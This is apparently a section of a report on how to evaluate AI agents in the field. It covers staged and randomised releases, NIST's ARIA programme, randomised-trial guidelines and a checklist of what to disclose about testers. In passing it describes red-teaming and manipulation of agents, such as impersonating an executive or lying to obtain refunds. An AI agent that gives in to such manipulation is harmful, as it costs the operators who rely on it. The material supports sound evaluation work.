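In a staged release, a developer gives an agent to a small group and widens access if the results are good. Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners who would use it to secure their own systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two tiers of access for its newest models. Everybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model, for beneficial work in those fields.

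Stages of this kind limit the damage from misuse, but their participants are a poor sample of eventual users. Vetted defenders are the least likely to attack, and firms that ask for early access tend to be keen, like Opower's first utilities. The pilot of Claude in Chrome likewise asked for trusted testers. Customers with early access to Claude Fable 5 ran their own tests, and Anthropic published some of their feedback. Their tasks were presumably closer to real work than an office prank, but a company can choose which customers to invite and which comments to publish.

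A developer that wants a forecast can choose the early users at random instead. Suppose an agent would have 20,000 sessions a day and fail in 1% of them. Giving it to a random 1% of customers would expose the fault while causing about two failures a day, compared with 200 after a full release. But rare faults would take longer to appear. At 200 sessions a day, a fault that occurs once in 50,000 sessions would take an average of 250 days to show up. Criminals may also ignore the agent until it has enough users to be worth attacking, so a first stage without attacks can't replace a paid red team.

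### NIST's field tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in 2024 called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It examines an application in three ways. Model testing checks whether the application can do what its developer says, red-teaming tests whether people can make it break its rules, and field testing examines what happens when people use it under more ordinary conditions. The pilot's scenarios were conversational. In one, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot.

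The useful idea for agents is to keep these tests separate. An office trial often combines all three, so one number covers both a colleague buying crisps and a colleague impersonating the chief executive. With separate results, a shop owner could see that an agent serves customers well but gives in to determined liars, and then limit its power to grant refunds. But field testing is much more expensive for an agent than for a chatbot, because it may need real stock, real suppliers and several weeks. Participants who know that NIST is studying them may also behave better than they would elsewhere.

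### Guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result. The template may be the most useful part for an insider trial, because a result stated this way is hard to mistake for a claim about other people. It covers the population, treatment, comparison, effect size and period. Applied to Project Deal, it would read roughly as follows: among 69 Anthropic employees who volunteered for a week-long office market, an agent running on Opus instead of Haiku made an estimated 2.07 more deals per person, and any claim about other people needs further evidence.

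Under the guidelines, researchers should also screen participants for experience with AI and plan in advance how they will compare groups. Such a comparison directly tests whether insiders differ from outsiders, but it needs many more people. With equal numbers of insiders and outsiders, the estimated difference between the effects in the two groups has four times the variance of the estimated overall effect. A study therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference as large as the overall effect, and sixteen times as many to detect one half that size. An experiment the size of Project Deal would grow from 69 people to 276 or 1,104.

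The guidelines set out four levels of transparency: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the materials and data, having an independent party verify them, and repeating the analysis or the study. METR's work at Anthropic provided independent scrutiny without public sharing. This is much better than a company's word, but nobody else can reanalyse the data. Reanalysis is useful because it can give different results. In a large project in the social and behavioural sciences that the guidelines cite, 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original numbers.

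Meeting all 33 guidelines would be a heavy burden for a start-up with a vending machine. Their designers rejected a lighter version because they thought strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research. A small developer would probably do better to describe its testers properly than to attempt an underpowered experiment.

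### What to disclose about the testers

Most of the information a reader needs costs almost nothing to collect during a trial and is hard to reconstruct later. A report on an agent trial should state:

- how many people took part, how many sessions each had, and how many of them work for the developer or operator or have social ties to them
- how the organisers recruited and paid them, and whether they could keep what they won from the agent or had to bear its mistakes
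- what they knew about the agent, how much experience they had with AI, and whether the organisers had invited them to break it
- how many times people tried to manipulate the agent, including failed attempts, and how this changed over time for each person
- who approved purchases, corrected errors or otherwise helped the agent
- when the model, prompts or tools changed
- who decided what counted as a failure, and how often independent raters agreed (Caban proposes a score of at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, when the result will decide whether to deploy)
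- which sessions or findings the developer left out, and why
- which users and situations the conclusion is meant to cover
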